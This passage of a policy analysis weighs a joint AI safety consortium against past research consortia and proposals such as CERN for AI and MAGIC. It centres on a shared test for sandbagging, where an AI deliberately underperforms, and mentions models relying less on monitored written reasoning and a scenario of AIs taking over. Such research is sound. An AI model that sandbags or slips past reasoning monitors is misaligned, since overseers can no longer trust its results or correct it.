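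Patents are less important in AI safety than in drugs. The Structural Genomics Consortium's ban on patents is a sacrifice for a scientist who might have patented a molecule, but an AI developer that keeps its training methods secret could accept the same ban and give up very little. An AI consortium would need a rule requiring members to disclose their findings, which is harder to enforce than a ban on patents. A patent application eventually becomes public, but nobody outside a company can see a test result that it never reported.

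The lack of a reward may be the most serious difference. An accepted biomarker can help a company get a drug approved, but no important customer or regulator yet rewards a developer whose model passes a sandbagging test, and the test can show that the product is not ready. Axios describes the pressure on developers as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone might be safer if all developers slowed down, but a company that slowed down alone could lose to its rivals.

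The *Singapore Consensus* says that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed. Better research will not change much if companies have no reason to use it. A consortium could still be useful, because regulators can hardly require a test that nobody has developed. But the incidents suggest that the body paying for the test should talk early to whoever might require it, as the drug companies did with their kidney markers.

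### Is there enough time?

Past consortia took from about a year to almost five years to produce substantial results. The last column shows when a consortium that starts work in January 2027 would produce them if it took as long.

| Consortium | Substantial result | Time from start | Equivalent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNP Consortium | 102,719 mapped genetic differences | 15 months | April 2028 |
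| MELLODDY | Joint models better than each company's own | About 3 years | Early 2030 |
| Japan's joint chip laboratory | Experimental machines and research on silicon | About 4 years | Early 2031 |
| Structural Genomics Consortium | 465 protein structures | About 4 years | Early 2031 |
| SEMATECH | Advanced machines beginning to reach chipmakers | Almost 5 years | Late 2031 |

The comparison is rough, since some consortia had useful partial results much sooner. It also leaves out the time needed to agree to form a consortium. Two drug-industry consortia needed at least 18 months to start. CERN, the European physics laboratory that many AI proposals take as their model, took longer. According to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, about 26 months passed between a French physicist's proposal in 1949 and the first agreement by 11 countries. Chatham House dates the laboratory's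 formal establishment to 1954.

Some forecasts leave much less time than that. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AIs take over the world in 2027, according to Transformer. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, though OpenAI could miss it by years.

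If OpenAI meets its target, even a consortium as fast as the SNP Consortium would finish about a month after the target date. If progress takes ten years longer, there is time for all five designs. Developers can't know how long they have, so they have good reason to prefer a design that produces something useful within a year and can continue for ten years.

The SNP Consortium was fast because it had one clearly defined task and hired laboratories that already knew how to do it. SEMATECH had to build a production line, and then its members discovered they disagreed about its purpose. CSIS reports that SEMATECH's organisers held planning workshops with the industry before and during the first year. It recommends similar planning for later consortia, but the workshops clearly did not settle every disagreement.

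An AI consortium could therefore begin with the sandbagging test alone and pay existing research groups to develop it. AI agents might speed up the experiments, but not necessarily the legal negotiations between companies. The Frontier Model Forum's members took about a year to negotiate their agreement on sharing warnings.

Tests also become outdated. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra relies less than its predecessors on written reasoning, which OpenAI's safety researchers had been using to watch for misbehaviour. This shift came months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted. A consortium that spent three years perfecting a way to read models' written reasoning might find that the newest models no longer produced much of it.

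Short timelines still give developers a strong reason to work on sandbagging first, because a company needs to know whether an AI is really trying before handing over its alignment research to it. Developers already use AI to supervise other AI, and Anthropic said in June that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, according to Axios.

### Proposals for a shared laboratory

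Researchers have proposed many kinds of joint laboratory, and they disagree about whether it should study safety or build the most powerful models itself.

The more modest proposals focus on research. The 2019 paper on cooperation suggests that companies work together on shared benchmarks, data for safety research and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has certain properties. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* discusses an international safety project like CERN or ITER, the large nuclear fusion experiment. Such a project could fund expensive research, let leading countries exchange findings securely and reduce each country's costs. The paper suggests joint appointments or advisory roles to keep the companies' experts involved.

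Felstead wants the developers to work together directly. They could exchange alignment methods to avoid repeating each other's work, and share computing power so that safety research still gets enough when it is scarce. Smaller companies could then run tests they can't afford now. The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, instead proposed a national laboratory called AI Sentinel. The institute argued that regulating AI would remain an unsolved research problem, so researchers and regulators should work unusually closely (*Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*).

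CFG, a European think tank, would go further and have Europe build its own trustworthy AI. Its *Building CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory controlled by its member countries, with two independent expert boards and different levels of membership to protect sensitive technology. The laboratory would be an EU Joint Undertaking, the same legal form as the Innovative Medicines Initiative. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, CFG argues that Europe could overtake the leading companies on safety because they invest far more in making AI capable than in making it safe. That may be true of research that needs little access to the companies' models, but a new laboratory would struggle to test the most advanced systems unless it built one or the companies gave it access to theirs.

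The most radical proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would make MAGIC the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other such work. A later post, *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, describes the ban as a limit on the computing power anyone else could use to create an AI, and says MAGIC would release its discoveries only after proving them safe. The post also concedes that the main thing missing is support from the leading countries and companies.

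This would remove the competitive pressure that makes sharing difficult, so the research would no longer be precompetitive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists MAGIC alongside two less exclusive ideas, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and an international joint AI lab, and suggests that a chance to share in the research could persuade countries to sign a safety treaty. According to PYMNTS, Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy have also worked out a possible design for an international laboratory.

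*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) questions whether companies should run such a project, even if they could agree on one. It argues that a private company would be making decisions for humanity as a whole, with little guarantee that it would share the benefits, and that companies are less secure than states. But a purely national project could frighten other countries into racing or making threats, so the paper favours a partnership between companies and an American-led group of allied governments.

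Supporters of a "CERN for AI" admit that the proposal lacks detail. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants to combine leading AI efforts in one secure project, and says the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, also favours an international body to research AI's risks, but points out that CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and that particle physics is an unusual science. Another difference is that no physics company stood to lose billions if CERN published its results. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* favours growing a large research programme out of existing groups over designing one from above. This would also avoid some of the delay in founding a new institution.

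### The sceptics' case

A consortium could slow down the research it is supposed to help. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warns that leading companies might do less safety work of their own if a shared project existed. A developer that puts $20 million into the common laboratory and cuts $30 million from its own safety team has reduced total safety spending by $10 million, even if it announces only the contribution. Shared decisions could also cause delays. OpenAI disclosed the July break-ins and reported results from its new test within about two months, and a committee of rivals would probably take longer.

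Developers might also end up with the same blind spots if they replace their separate tests with one standard. Felstead expects joint testing to reveal problems that a single company would miss, which is likely if each partner brings a different test. Suppose three tests each miss 20 of every 100 sandbagging models. If their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than one model in 100 will get past all three. A single, better test that misses only 10 will let through more than ten times as many, and every company will miss the same ones. Real tests would share some mistakes, so the gap would be smaller, but a consortium should still keep several independent tests.

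Finally, a company could point to its consortium membership when governments ask for stricter rules, while carrying on much as before. The Chinese journalist 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that one person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum doubted that the planned standards body would solve the real problem. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation.

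This suspicion is hard to disprove in advance because sincere and cosmetic consortia would make similar announcements, but their members would behave differently. A developer that takes the sandbagging test seriously would let outsiders run it on unreleased models and say beforehand what score would delay a release.
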